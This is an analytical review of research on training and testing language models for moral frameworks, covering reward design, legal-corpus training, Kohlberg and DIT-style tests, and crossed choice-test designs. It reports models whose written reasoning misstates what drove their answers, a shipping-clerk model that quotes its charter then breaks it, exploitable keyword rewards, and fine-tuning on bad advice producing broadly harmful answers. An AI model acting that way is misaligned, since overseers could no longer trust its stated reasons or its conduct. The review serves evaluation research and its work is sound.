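In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tried to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide according to a named ethical theory. They took 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, who asks what a choice would show about one's character. Claude's choices became the labels. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will. The utilitarian label is to kill the soldier, and the other two labels are not to kill him.

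An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas that divided the theories, trained on 119 and tested on 50 others. They trained a separate copy of the model for each theory, by reinforcement learning, with a reward in two parts:

R = R(decision) + R(keywords)

The decision part is +3 if the chosen action matches the theory's label, −1 if it doesn't, and −3 if the answer gives no clear decision. The keyword part is min(0.3k, 2), where k is the number of words from the theory's keyword list that appear in the model's written reasoning.

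A model can earn the maximum reasoning reward just by using seven different listed words. A sentence rejecting utilitarianism would earn as much as one applying it if both contained the same listed words. An and Du capped this reward so that vocabulary could not make up for a wrong decision. The cap achieves this, since a wrong action with the maximum reasoning reward scores 1, while a right action with none of the listed words scores 3. But the words add the same amount whether the action is right or wrong. They also matter more than the cap suggests, because the training method samples four answers to each dilemma and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When all four choose the same action, their scores differ only because of vocabulary.

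The test, at least, ignored vocabulary and counted decisions. Its prompt named no theory, although it did announce a moral dilemma, so it tested default use of a particular theory but not default use of moral reasoning in general. If s(f) is the share of the model's choices that match theory f, weighted by how probable the model made each choice, the alignment score is

S(f) = exp(s(f)/τ) / Σ exp(s(g)/τ)

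where the sum runs over the three theories and a smaller τ, called the temperature, exaggerates the differences between them. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964, a gain of 0.757, and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657, a gain of 0.450. Virtue ethics started highest, at 0.586, and training towards it only lowered the score.

These gains are not the share of decisions that changed. Since every s(f) lies between 0 and 1, a τ of 1 would limit the score to e/(e + 2), or about 0.58. An and Du do not report τ, but it must have been much smaller. If τ was 0.1, the utilitarian model matched the utilitarian labels about 42 percentage points more often than the deontological ones, which is a large shift. The deontological model would have matched the deontological labels only about 9 points more often than the utilitarian ones, and that was at the score's peak halfway through training,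 after which it fell.

I would also hesitate to call what the first model learned utilitarianism.

In the soldier dilemma, the utilitarian answer is also the drastic one. If that is common in the data, a model could do well by learning to choose the drastic option. The test dilemmas were new, but they came from the same collection and had the same two-option format, so they would not expose this shortcut. It would show up in dilemmas where the drastic option does less good. An and Du compared the trained models with the starting model, not with a copy rewarded only for its decisions, so their results don't show whether the keyword reward affected the choices.

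### Rewarding better arguments

A word list is a crude measure of moral reasoning, and having a model judge the arguments is an obvious improvement. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), at Google DeepMind, did this in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and had Gemma-4 4B, another small model, argue each one from five assigned theories. The model wrote eight answers per prompt and compared them in pairs for quality of argument, and training reinforced the answers that won.

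The model mostly learned a tone, which De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call "a register, not an ethical doctrine". Between its first and second pass through the dilemmas, it used "must" and "should" much more often, wrote shorter sentences, and conceded less to the other side under all five theories. When it argued as a Kantian, its use of Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand.

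Along with the new tone, the trained model gave more consistent verdicts. On ambiguous dilemmas from the collection that An and Du also used, swapping the order of the two options reversed the original model's verdict 14.3% of the time and the trained model's 6.6%. But the verdicts did not improve. In everyday disputes, the trained model sided with the person telling the story 44.0% of the time, about as often as before training (45.3%). It accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

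De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained one small model, once per configuration, and rewarded good argument rather than loyalty to a theory, so their result doesn't contradict An and Du's. Training made the model talk of obligations and keep its verdict when the options were swapped, but it didn't improve the model's moral judgement. These two habits make a model look committed to a framework, so a test that relies on them could be misleading.

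### What verdicts carry over

Many earlier attempts to teach models morality used short situations with a verdict attached. One example in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes someone reminding a coworker who crashed into their car to pay for the repair. The dataset labels this as fairness and pairs it with a rule of thumb about paying for damage one causes and the judgement "You should".

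Liu and colleagues trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to name the moral concern behind a situation or a rule of thumb. For comparison, they also trained it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. As they increased the number of training examples from 1,000 to 210,000, accuracy on new reviews approached 100%, while accuracy on new moral cases barely changed on one dataset and did not improve on the other.

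Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a language model learns what a word means from the words that appear around it, but the description of a situation often doesn't state what matters morally. The dataset counts both kicking a child out of his own birthday party and hiding a marijuana habit from one's mother as subverting authority, yet the descriptions have almost nothing in common. A model that groups situations by wording will therefore judge a new case correctly only if it has seen a similarly worded one. They call this the "pragmatic dilemma", after pragmatics, the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words.

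They looked for the same pattern in two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, which they trained to write rules of thumb and verdicts. For each test situation, they drew a sample of training situations and ranked them by how similar the model's activations were, giving more weight to cases the model had learned well. For 91% to nearly 100% of test situations, the model favored the answers from the more similar half of the sample. Training the models to name the moral concern before answering made their answers match the reference answers better, but in most comparisons it did not make the ten most similar training cases more likely to share the test case's moral concern.

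The ranking result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that had grasped the moral structure of these situations would also have similar activations for morally similar cases and reuse their verdicts. The finding about shared moral concerns is stronger evidence, although it depends on labels that reasonable people could dispute. Disputable labels might also explain why accuracy stopped rising, since more data does not help a model predict the arbitrary part of a label. Liu and colleagues argue that the task can't have been too hard, because BERT reached almost perfect accuracy on the training examples for rules of thumb, but a model can also reach that accuracy by memorising arbitrary labels.

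I think this suggests that what models of this size learn from verdicts without explanations carries over mainly to similar cases. A model trained only on the outcomes of product liability cases might handle melted heaters well and still miss the same kind of danger in an unfamiliar product. This may not hold for all moral training data. Kutasov and colleagues wrote advice dialogues with full explanations, and training on them improved conduct in tests that looked quite different.

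### Legal text and legal skill

Court decisions give both verdicts and the reasons for them, and developers have trained models on many such decisions. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey, finds that case documents are the most important material for continued pretraining, in which an existing model is trained to predict text from a new field. In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a family of Chinese models that they midtrained on about 100 billion tokens, about 60% of them from legal text, including judgments, statutes, textbooks and commentary. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning followed, and the developers write of a "Legal Mentality" emerging from the last stage. Their evidence is that the models do better on legal tasks than much larger general models, which is evidence of competence rather than of a preference for legal reasoning.

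Training on legal texts doesn't always make a model much better even at legal tasks. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on roughly 100 billion tokens, mostly Taiwanese and German law, and then fine-tuned it on instructions and legal tasks. Its accuracy on four-option questions from Taiwan's bar and judicial exams rose from 24.9%, about the same as guessing, to 28.6%. Its accuracy on questions from a law journal did not change. A different model, fine-tuned only on the legal tasks, improved from 27.2% to 37.8% on the exam questions, but its grade for legal essays fell from 74 to 62.

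Training on legal text can also make a model less likely to admit that it lacks part of the relevant law. For *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions about Korean fire-safety rules, each of which requires two linked provisions. One provision might set a limit as a fraction of a building's floor area, while the other defines floor area. The researchers then withheld the second provision and told the model to say so if it had too little evidence to determine the answer. Continued pretraining on legal text made two Qwen3 models more accurate when they had both provisions or neither, but with only one, they became less likely to admit that they could not tell.

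Chae and colleagues conclude that legal pretraining sharpens "in-domain fluency and answer commitment" but reduces caution. Part of this effect may be less worrying, because the model could have answered from memory if the legal corpus contained the missing provision. Even so, it would have ignored an instruction to rely on the evidence it was given, which a careful lawyer would not do.

That experiment measured a disposition, which is unusual in this literature. Researchers who check legal models for side effects mostly test whether the models have lost general ability. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), on German law, tested school science and general knowledge and found that scores hardly changed. Those scores could have stayed the same even if the model's values had changed.

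Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, came closer to testing values. They wrote 887 requests for help with conduct that would violate the American Bar Association's rules for lawyers, and counted a refusal as the only safe answer. They also wrote similar requests for finance and medicine. Across 19 models, strong general-purpose models met basic expectations, while specialised ones often failed. But the models had different training histories, and the specialised ones may have failed because they had less safety training. To find out what effect the legal text had, researchers would have to give the same requests to one model before and after training it on legal text.

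### Good and bad legal advice

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, measured moral conduct after training on legal material. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and incorrect legal advice. The errors were obvious in some sets and subtle in others. One model trained mostly on subtle errors wrote that American patents go to whoever can prove they had the idea first. The United States now gives priority to the first to file, but the model supported its wrong answer with plausible detail about lab notebooks and priority proceedings.

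The trained models then answered questions from public tests of misalignment, and a judge model rated each answer from 1 (good) to 5 (evil). The table gives the share of answers rated 4 or 5, which Ouyang and colleagues call the evil rate.

| Correct advice in the training set | Evil rate, obvious errors | Evil rate, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29.7% | 46.5% |
| 25% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | 0% | 0% |

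All the sets consisted of answers to legal questions, so legal vocabulary should have been about equally common in each, though Ouyang and colleagues did not measure it. The evil rate still ranged from zero to almost half, so the difference came from the quality of the advice rather than the legal language. The answers with subtle errors read most like competent legal writing, yet at 90% of the data they raised the evil rate the most.

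This experiment could not have shown whether training on sound legal advice improves a model's values. GPT-4o's evil rate was 0% before any fine-tuning, so it could not fall any further. Also, no model was trained on entirely correct advice, since the point marked "100% correct" in the graphs is the original GPT-4o.

"Evil" may also be too strong a word. In one example that Ouyang and colleagues print, a finance model advises someone to pour water on burning oil. That is terrible advice, but a model trained to give bad advice on one subject may simply be giving it on another, with no change in its values. The paper also has some careless errors. For example, it prints the finance models' moral scores twice and gives none for the health models, so I would rely on the broad pattern in the legal results rather than the exact percentages.

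### A push in one direction

An and Du changed how a small model decides with only 119 dilemmas, and Li and colleagues got a similar result by putting documents about a value before ambiguous examples. Deliberate shifts are therefore possible, and a model shifted this way is useful for checking that a test can detect a shift. In both cases, however, the researchers chose the direction of the shift first. The utilitarian run always rewarded the utilitarian action, even in dilemmas where a deontologist would have called it wrong.

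A general corpus of legal and moral texts is not consistent in this way. A library of moral philosophy contains Mill, Kant and two centuries of their followers' arguments against each other. A volume of law reports contains the losing side's arguments, dissenting judgments and decisions that a higher court later overturned. Training a model to predict all this text rewards it for continuing a passage of Kant as Kant would and a dissent as the dissenting judge would, not for taking a side. An and Du relied on a similar idea. Before the reinforcement learning, they taught the model its answer format with equal amounts of reasoning from all three theories, to avoid favouring any of them.

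Training on a mixed corpus could still shift a model's preferences. Most judgments end with an order that one side must obey, and a model might learn respect for rules from these orders even though the rules conflict. An and Du suspect that their model's initial preference for virtue ethics came from patterns in its pretraining text. They may be right, but they did not test this. Some legal projects, such as LegalOne, could supply better evidence because they start from openly available models and release the models they train. Anyone could give the same moral choices to a LegalOne model and to the model it started from, although a difference between them might also come from the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed training on the legal text.

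## Judging a model's framework from its written reasoning

The most direct way to test whether a model prefers a framework is to give it moral dilemmas, ask it to explain its answers, and classify the explanations. An explanation that adds up benefits and harms counts as utilitarian, and one that rests on a duty counts as deontological. The method is inexpensive and doesn't require access to the model's activations, and another language model can classify the explanations. Psychologists used a slower version on people for decades but never fully agreed on whether it measured moral thinking or verbal skill.

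### From interviews to a multiple-choice test

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg interviewed people about invented dilemmas. In the best-known one, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife after failing to get it by other means. Kohlberg sorted the reasons people gave, rather than their decisions, into six stages. At stages 1 and 2, people appeal to punishment and self-interest. At stages 3 and 4, which Kohlberg called conventional, they appeal to other people's expectations and to law and order. At stages 5 and 6, which he called postconventional, they appeal to principles that they use to judge the laws themselves. Kohlberg thought people move through these stages in a fixed order, though many stop partway.

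The psychologist James Rest kept much of this theory but distrusted the interviews. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) point out that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like John Rawls, the philosopher whose theory of justice Kohlberg had used to define stage 6. The psychologist Carol Gilligan's interviewees sounded like feminists, and a third team's interviewees said they did not deliberate about their moral actions at all. Rest and colleagues argue that people know what they decided but have poor access to how they decided it. In one experiment they cite, people saw drawings of irregular polygons too briefly to notice them. They later preferred those polygons to new ones and could not say why.

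Rest's alternative, the Defining Issues Test, which first appeared in 1974, asks people to recognise good reasons instead of producing them. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) presents a revised version with five dilemmas. In one, a father in a famine considers stealing food from a rich man's hoard. The respondent rates the importance of twelve questions about the case, such as whether the community's laws should be upheld or whether stealing would do more total good, then ranks the top four. The original test's main score was the share of a respondent's preferences that went to postconventional items.

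To catch people who pick whatever sounds most impressive, the test includes five meaningless items with grand vocabulary or complicated syntax. "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" reads like one of these, although Rest and colleagues do not label it. Each item earns four points when ranked first, three when ranked second, and so on. If the meaningless items earn more than ten points across the whole test, the researchers discard the answer sheet.

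This check detects respondents who choose items only for how they sound, but not those who understand the high-minded items and pick them to look high-minded.

### Posing and verbal ability

In 1983 the psychologists Emler, Renwick and Malone argued that the test mostly measured politics. *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies* (Narvaez, Getz and colleagues, 1999) quotes them as saying that moral reasoning and political attitudes are "by and large one and the same thing". They also reported that respondents could raise their scores by posing as someone with different politics. Pretending doesn't give anyone a more advanced way of thinking, so these respondents must have already understood the higher-scoring reasons and declined to choose them when answering as themselves. *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning* (1989) tested the idea on 75 politically active young adults,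 who completed a measure of moral reasoning from their own perspective and from a contrasting one. The results again favoured the political interpretation.

Thoma and colleagues (1999), in *What does the DIT measure?*, accept that politics and moral judgement overlap but deny that political identity explains the scores. Evidence from Narvaez and colleagues supports them. In a liberal and a conservative congregation in the same Minnesota neighbourhood, test scores, political identity and religious belief each helped predict opinions on issues such as abortion and free speech, and together they predicted them well (a multiple correlation of 0.79). The score therefore adds information beyond political identity. However, a test that is informative when people answer honestly can still be easy to fake.

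Another challenge to the Defining Issues Test is that its scores may reflect verbal ability. For *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal-Ability*, Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) gave the test to adolescents in the top 0.5% of intellectual ability, who outscored university freshmen four or five years older. When the researchers compared several psychological traits, this advantage appeared to come from verbal ability rather than moral precocity. They found no support for the hypothesis that the test measures something distinct from verbal ability, and advised anyone studying moral reasoning to measure verbal ability as well.

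Rest and colleagues answer with a review of more than 20 studies, in which the scores predicted education, conduct and political opinions better than verbal ability or general intelligence alone. Thoma, the review's lead author, also helped develop the test, which is a reason for some caution. *Assessing the relationship among Defining Issues Test scores and crystallised and fluid intellectual indices* (Pitt Derryberry, Jones and colleagues, 2007) still described the findings on intelligence as conflicting.

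Both worries are more serious for language models. Rest moved to a recognition test partly because many people think better than they can explain, but a language model can explain almost any position, including ones that play no part in its decisions. Posing is also easy, since a prompt can make the same model argue like a Kantian or a cynic. Training on court opinions and moral philosophy also develops the verbal skill that Sanders and colleagues suspected the test of measuring. Greater fluency alone would therefore improve the moral arguments a model writes after such training.

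Two of the psychologists' precautions would also work well for language models. A tester could add impressive-sounding but meaningless statements to a list of reasons and see whether the trained model ranks them higher than the original model did. The tester could also measure how much the training improved the model's legal and philosophical prose on tasks that involve no decision, and check whether its moral answers changed more than that improvement would explain.

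### Moral ventriloquism

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied Kohlberg's stages to 13 language models, from the small Ministral 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used six classic dilemmas, including Heinz's and the trolley problem, with prompts that asked for a direct answer, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or told the model to respond as a moral philosopher. Other language models then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 answers.

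| Stage | What the reasons appeal to | Model answers | Typical human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | Law and social order | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | Rights and shared agreements | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | Universal principles | 31% | about 5% |

Of the models' answers, 86% were at the top two stages, 5 and 6, compared with about 20% for people. Nothing the researchers varied changed the average stage much. The smallest model averaged 5.17, and no model averaged below 5. The averages for each dilemma ranged from 5.28 to 5.61. Models averaged 5.61 when asked to answer as a moral philosopher and 5.20 when asked a plain question, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some models also argued at stage 5 or 6 but chose an action that the researchers thought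 better suited to stage 3 or 4, a mismatch the researchers call moral decoupling.

Kasat and colleagues propose that these models engage in "moral ventriloquism", meaning that alignment training has taught them the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it. They present the stage scores as a direct finding and the ventriloquism as a hypothesis that would need evidence from inside the models to confirm.

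The finding about language is convincing, but the comparison with people is rougher than it looks in the table. Kasat and colleagues cite the Moral Machine experiment as one source of their human baseline, but that experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should spare and did not score Kohlberg's stages. They also calculate a statistical distance between models and people but give two incompatible ranges for it, so the plain percentages are more reliable. Even the percentages may reflect articulateness more than morality. Rest and colleagues observe that postconventional reasons are rare when people have to produce them in an interview and much less rare when people only have to recognise them. A model has to produce its reasons too, and models are very good at producing text.

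The evidence is weaker for ventriloquism, the claim that the models reproduce moral language without the reasoning behind it. A model could reason morally without having developed as children do. Children who reach abstract principles first reason in terms of punishment and rules, but a model learns from the writing of adults, so there is no reason to expect it to repeat that sequence. Comparing large and small models also doesn't show how any one model develops. The judges were language models trained as assistants, and may have given higher scores to a style they share. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what developers train assistants to say, so their interpretation risks being circular.

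The study uses Qwen3-30B Coder as a partial control because a model specialised in programming should have had less training in moral language. It reports that this model uses a sparser moral vocabulary and scores lower than the others. But the model's average score is 5.33, higher than six of the other twelve models, including the general-purpose Qwen3-32B, which is about the same size and averages 5.00. The most important comparison would be with base models, but all 13 models had been trained beyond that stage. The study therefore can't show that alignment training produced the moral rhetoric, which could also have come from the many discussions of the Heinz dilemma and the trolley problem in pretraining text.

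Kasat and colleagues also take the models' tendency to get the same stage across dilemmas as a sign that they aren't reasoning about the particular dilemma. A stage is too coarse a label to support that conclusion. A model could defend the theft by appealing to the wife's right to life, oppose a broken promise by appealing to fairness, and get stage 5 both times, even though each answer addressed what mattered in that case.

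The decoupling result bears more directly on whether reasons drive decisions, but it is also hard to interpret. Across all the models, the stage of the reasons was strongly associated with the choice of action (Cramér's V of 0.61, where 0 is unrelated and 1 is perfectly associated). The mismatches were concentrated in a few mid-sized models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout. An action also has no stage of its own, since someone might refuse to steal the drug out of fear of prison, respect for the law, or a principle about property. Rest and colleagues use a better measure with people, which compares each reason with the action it supports. For example, a respondent who gives most weight to upholding the law would be expected to advise Heinz against stealing.

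Even a perfect match between the framework in a model's written reasoning and its answers would be only weak evidence that the model used that framework to reach them. A model that chose each answer first and then wrote a justification to fit it would show the same strong association. Mismatches are evidence that the model did not use the framework.

The judges also tended to assign higher stages to answers with denser meaning and more complex sentences, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.55. This doesn't prove that they were scoring the prose, since sophisticated ideas often need sophisticated sentences. But Sanders and colleagues raised the same difficulty about people, and the study had nothing like Rest's meaningless items to help resolve it.

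Stage scores have other drawbacks for a study of normative training. The models already score near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a corpus of moral philosophy to raise their scores. Training that succeeded in making a model defer to legal rules could lower its score, because deciding by what the statute requires is stage 4 reasoning. The scale also doesn't distinguish between moral theories, since Rest and colleagues count nearly all modern moral philosophers as postconventional, including utilitarians and their opponents.

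### Several frameworks in one answer

Classifying answers by framework instead of stage avoids the last problem but has another. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) separately classified each step of the reasoning that GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B wrote about 1,200 scenarios. The researchers prompted each model to identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and form a judgement.

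Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among five frameworks at every step. Three were deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The other two were contractualism, which tests an action by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and contractarianism, which tests it by rules that self-interested bargainers would accept. The framework with the most points is the dominant one for that step, and the drift rate of a four-step answer is

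drift = (number of times the dominant framework changes) / 3

Most of the models' answers did not follow a single theory. The average drift rate was between 55% and 58% in all three models, and only 16% to 18% of answers kept the same dominant framework throughout. The models were still more consistent than chance. If each step's framework were drawn at random from the five, the drift rate would be 80%, and fewer than 1% of answers would keep one framework throughout.

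The "dominant" framework at a typical step received only about 35 of the 100 points, while an even split among the five frameworks would give each 20. GPT-5 leaned towards deontology at the first, second and fourth steps, and Llama towards virtue ethics. At the third step all three models moved towards utilitarianism. Huang and colleagues avoided words such as "duties" and "consequences" in the prompt, but they acknowledge that asking for multiple perspectives may have led the models to weigh costs and benefits. The second step's question about intentions could likewise have led them to discuss character. Some of the switching may therefore come from the instructions.

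There is also some reason to doubt the labels. Human annotators divided the points much as GPT-OSS-120B did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.859, where 1 means identical proportions. But similarity can be high without close agreement, because flat distributions resemble one another. Huang and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a split of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0. An annotator who ignored the text and gave every framework 20 points would reach 0.82 against that split.

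Whether a switch counts as a flaw in the reasoning depends heavily on the grader. Human annotators accepted 94% of switches as logically justified. The scoring model's average for justified switching was 0.19 out of 1, even though answers with no switches automatically received a 1. For Llama, the 17.7% of answers with no switches account for nearly all of its average, and the answers that did switch averaged about 0.02. Annotators who rated overall coherence gave answers with and without switches the same score, about 81 out of 100.

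Mixing moral frameworks is probably often an ordinary part of a model's reasoning. Huang and colleagues compared four ways of answering 100 scenarios with six OpenAI models. When the models reasoned in steps and used any frameworks they liked, their verdicts matched the benchmark's labels 60.8% of the time. When they had to use one assigned framework, they matched 53.4% of the time, no better than when they answered without structured steps. This suggests that mixing frameworks helps a model agree with common moral judgement. It doesn't show that single-framework reasoning is worse reasoning, because the 53.4% averages over all five frameworks, and a strict contractarian may reach an unpopular verdict by applying contractarianism correctly.

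People mix their reasons as well. Rest and colleagues dropped the idea of a "stage 4 person" and described respondents by how much weight each gave to personal interests, maintaining norms and postconventional ideals. In more than 40,000 completed tests, every type of respondent drew on all three. Judges also mix reasons when they discuss the wording of a statute, then earlier cases, then the consequences of ruling either way. A memo on the electric heaters might begin with the duty to warn customers, go on to the likely number of injuries, and finish with what a responsible company would do.

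A model may therefore have no single framework for a test to find. It is better to measure how much weight the model gives each kind of consideration, and whether training changes those weights. A tester who gives each answer one label could miss a real shift, for example if legal duties went from a minor consideration to a major one without becoming the main one. The tester could also report a large shift when two frameworks with nearly equal weight had only swapped rank.

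Answers that keep to one framework may still be harder to change through persuasion. Huang and colleagues took 20 answers that kept to one framework and 20 that drifted, and challenged each with three persuasive messages. The models changed or modified their judgement in 88% of the challenges to drifting answers and 68% of the challenges to consistent ones. Nearly all of the reliable difference came from messages that recast the case in terms of consequences, which succeeded against 80% of drifting answers and 40% of consistent ones. Appeals to authority worked almost every time on both groups. The comparison is tentative because it covers only 40 answers, each counted three times. It is also weak evidence that a framework takes priority under conflict, since the models usually changed or modified their judgement even when their answers had been consistent.

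The same researchers looked for the frameworks in the activations of Llama and Qwen. They trained probes, simple classifiers discussed in a later section, to predict how the scoring model would divide its 100 points at each step. The best probes had 22% less error for Llama and 17% less for Qwen than predictions based only on the step number. So the activations contain some information about the framework. But the researchers recorded them at the last token of each step, after the model had written the passage being scored. If a model had just written "duty", its activations would reflect that word whether or not duty had affected its judgement.

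Huang and colleagues' steering experiment leaves open whether a framework's considerations change a model's decision. They took a direction that separated consistent answers from drifting ones and added it to the models' activations. With steering, the accuracy lead of consistent answers over drifting ones grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen, while a 1.3-point lead disappeared in Llama. Only the steered models ran in a compressed form, so compression could account for part of either change. The direction also represented consistency in general, not any one framework.

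### Whether the reasoning drives the answer

Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what produced the answer. Kasat and colleagues summarise two well-known studies that found written reasoning is often unfaithful. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's step-by-step explanation can be fluent and still misrepresent the cause of its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues extended the finding to models trained to reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Stronger models have since replaced those two, so how often this happens may have changed.

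A simple experiment can show whether a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its decision. Suppose the retailer's manager submits the request about the heaters many times, and half of the requests mention in passing that the finance director would like the stock gone. If the model recommends selling more often in that half, the remark has influenced it. If its memos justify the sale by the low number of complaints and never mention the director, they have omitted that influence. The experimenter can be sure of this without knowing how the model works, because the remark was the only difference between the two sets of requests.

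Experiments of this kind show that a stated reason can be incomplete, but not that stated reasons never matter. When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, it computes the answer from text that includes that reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer. A researcher could test whether it does by editing the reasoning, for instance by replacing a sentence about the danger to customers with one about storage costs, and letting the model continue. If the recommendation stays the same after many such edits, the original sentence probably didn't affect it. If the recommendation changes, the sentence had some influence, although the model might respond differently to an inserted sentence than to one it wrote itself. An explanation that the model writes after its recommendation can't have affected that recommendation.

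In a more recent example of the gap between written reasoning and behavior, a shipping-clerk model trained by Baines and colleagues sometimes quoted its charter and then broke it. A classifier given only the reasoning would have labeled the model as preferring rules.

Training can also widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and the framework it actually uses. When developers grade moral reasoning by how it reads, as An and Du did with their keyword reward, they train the model to produce the same features that a tester would later want to use as evidence. Training on a legal corpus has a similar but weaker effect, because the model learns what a well-reasoned opinion looks like.

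To separate the two, Kasat and colleagues propose pairs of dilemmas in which the response with the most prestigious moral language conflicts with the right action. A model following its rhetoric would then answer differently from one following the facts, and researchers would need to judge only the choices, not the quality of the prose. The hard part is deciding which action is right, which is easier for a legal rule with clear conditions than for the Heinz dilemma.

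Written reasoning still helps the tester decide what to test. If the heater memo cites a duty to warn, for example, the tester can add to the facts that every buyer has already received a warning. Each reason the model gives implies that its recommendation should change under some conditions and not others, and the tester can check this by changing the facts and counting the model's choices.

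## Choice tests that separate a value from its wording

Counting choices spares a tester from grading a model's prose, but the options are prose too. Suppose the retailer's manager asks the model to choose between two plans for the heaters:

- "In line with our obligations, hold the heaters until an engineer has tested them."
- "To optimise the schedule, sell the heaters this week."

A model that picks the first plan may be giving weight to customers' safety, or it may just favour sentences that mention obligations, because such sentences often appear on the winning side in court opinions. Training on a legal corpus could strengthen either tendency, and the model would make the same choice.

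### Two unknowns need two tests

A choice test measures p, the proportion of runs in which the model picks a given option. Testers often convert p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. On this scale, the effects of separate influences on a choice can be added without pushing the proportion below 0% or above 100%.

Let a be the pull of one value over another, here customer safety over a quick sale. Let b be the pull of the wording that usually goes with the first value over the wording that usually goes with the second, here the language of obligation over the language of scheduling. In the manager's question each value has its own vocabulary, so the log-odds of choosing safety are

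M = a + b

One equation cannot determine both a and b. If the model chooses safety 80% of the time, M is 1.39. That fits a model with a = 1.39 and b = 0, which prefers safety and ignores the phrasing. It fits a = 0 and b = 1.39 equally well. It also fits a = −1 and b = 2.39, a model that prefers the quick sale but usually chooses safety because the word "obligations" affects it more. Asking more questions of the same kind makes the estimate of M more precise but does not separate a from b.

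The remedy is to swap the opening phrases. The model now chooses between "To optimise the schedule, hold the heaters until an engineer has tested them" and "In line with our obligations, sell the heaters this week". The wording now pulls against safety, so the log-odds of choosing safety are

S = a − b

and the two tests together give

a = (M + S) / 2 and b = (M − S) / 2

Suppose the model chooses safety in 80% of matched runs and 30% of swapped runs. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.85, so the pull toward safety is a = 0.27 and the pull toward the wording is b = 1.12. Most of the apparent preference for safety was a preference for the wording. With neutral wording, the model would choose safety only about 57% of the time. This test is the simplest crossed design, which pairs every value with every wording.

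Small samples can easily mislead here. With n independent runs of each test, the standard error of a is

½ √[1 / (n p(1 − p)) + 1 / (n q(1 − q))]

where p and q are the matched and swapped proportions. For 100 runs of each test that comes to about 0.17, so chance alone could produce an a of 0.27. For 400 runs it is about 0.08. The runs also need to cover many scenarios, since 400 answers to one question show only how the model answers that question.

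The same arithmetic applies to a model before and after fine-tuning. The table shows one starting model and two possible results of training it.

| | Chooses safety, matched | Chooses safety, swapped | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 45% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| After, mostly wording learned | 80% | 30% | 0.27 | 1.12 |
| After, mostly value learned | 80% | 70% | 1.12 | 0.27 |

A tester who ran only the matched test would see a rise from 60% to 80% in both cases and report the same success. The swapped test shows that *a* increased by 0.17 in one case and 1.02 in the other. To attribute the rise to the corpus, the tester would also subtract the change in a copy of the model trained on the same amount of unrelated text.

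Training can also make a model more decisive about everything. If training doubles every log-odds, a goes from 0.10 to 0.20 even though safety matters no more relative to wording than it did before. Comparing the ratio of a to b before and after training helps to catch this, as does testing whether the model has also become more decisive on choices unrelated to law or morals.

### When value and wording interact

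The sums assume that the wording adds the same amount whichever value it accompanies, which could easily be false. Talk of obligations might make a model less likely to choose a plan to sell suspect heaters, or the danger to customers might affect its choice only when described in legal language.

Two further tests can check. In one, both plans open with the phrase about obligations, and in the other both open with the phrase about the schedule. If value and wording simply add, each of these tests gives a. If the results differ, no single number describes the pull of the value. The a from the matched and swapped tests is then the average of the two. To see why, write U(safety, obligation) for the strength of the safety plan in the language of obligation, and so on for the other three versions:

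M + S = [U(safety, obligation) − U(sale, schedule)] + [U(safety, schedule) − U(sale, obligation)]

= [U(safety, obligation) − U(sale, obligation)] + [U(safety, schedule) − U(sale, schedule)]

Suppose the model chooses safety 77% of the time when both plans mention obligations and 34% of the time when both mention the schedule. The log-odds are 1.21 and −0.66, and their average is again 0.27. But this model prefers safety only when the text sounds legal, and otherwise prefers the sale. It therefore fails the test for default use, which an experimenter who reported only a = 0.27 would miss.

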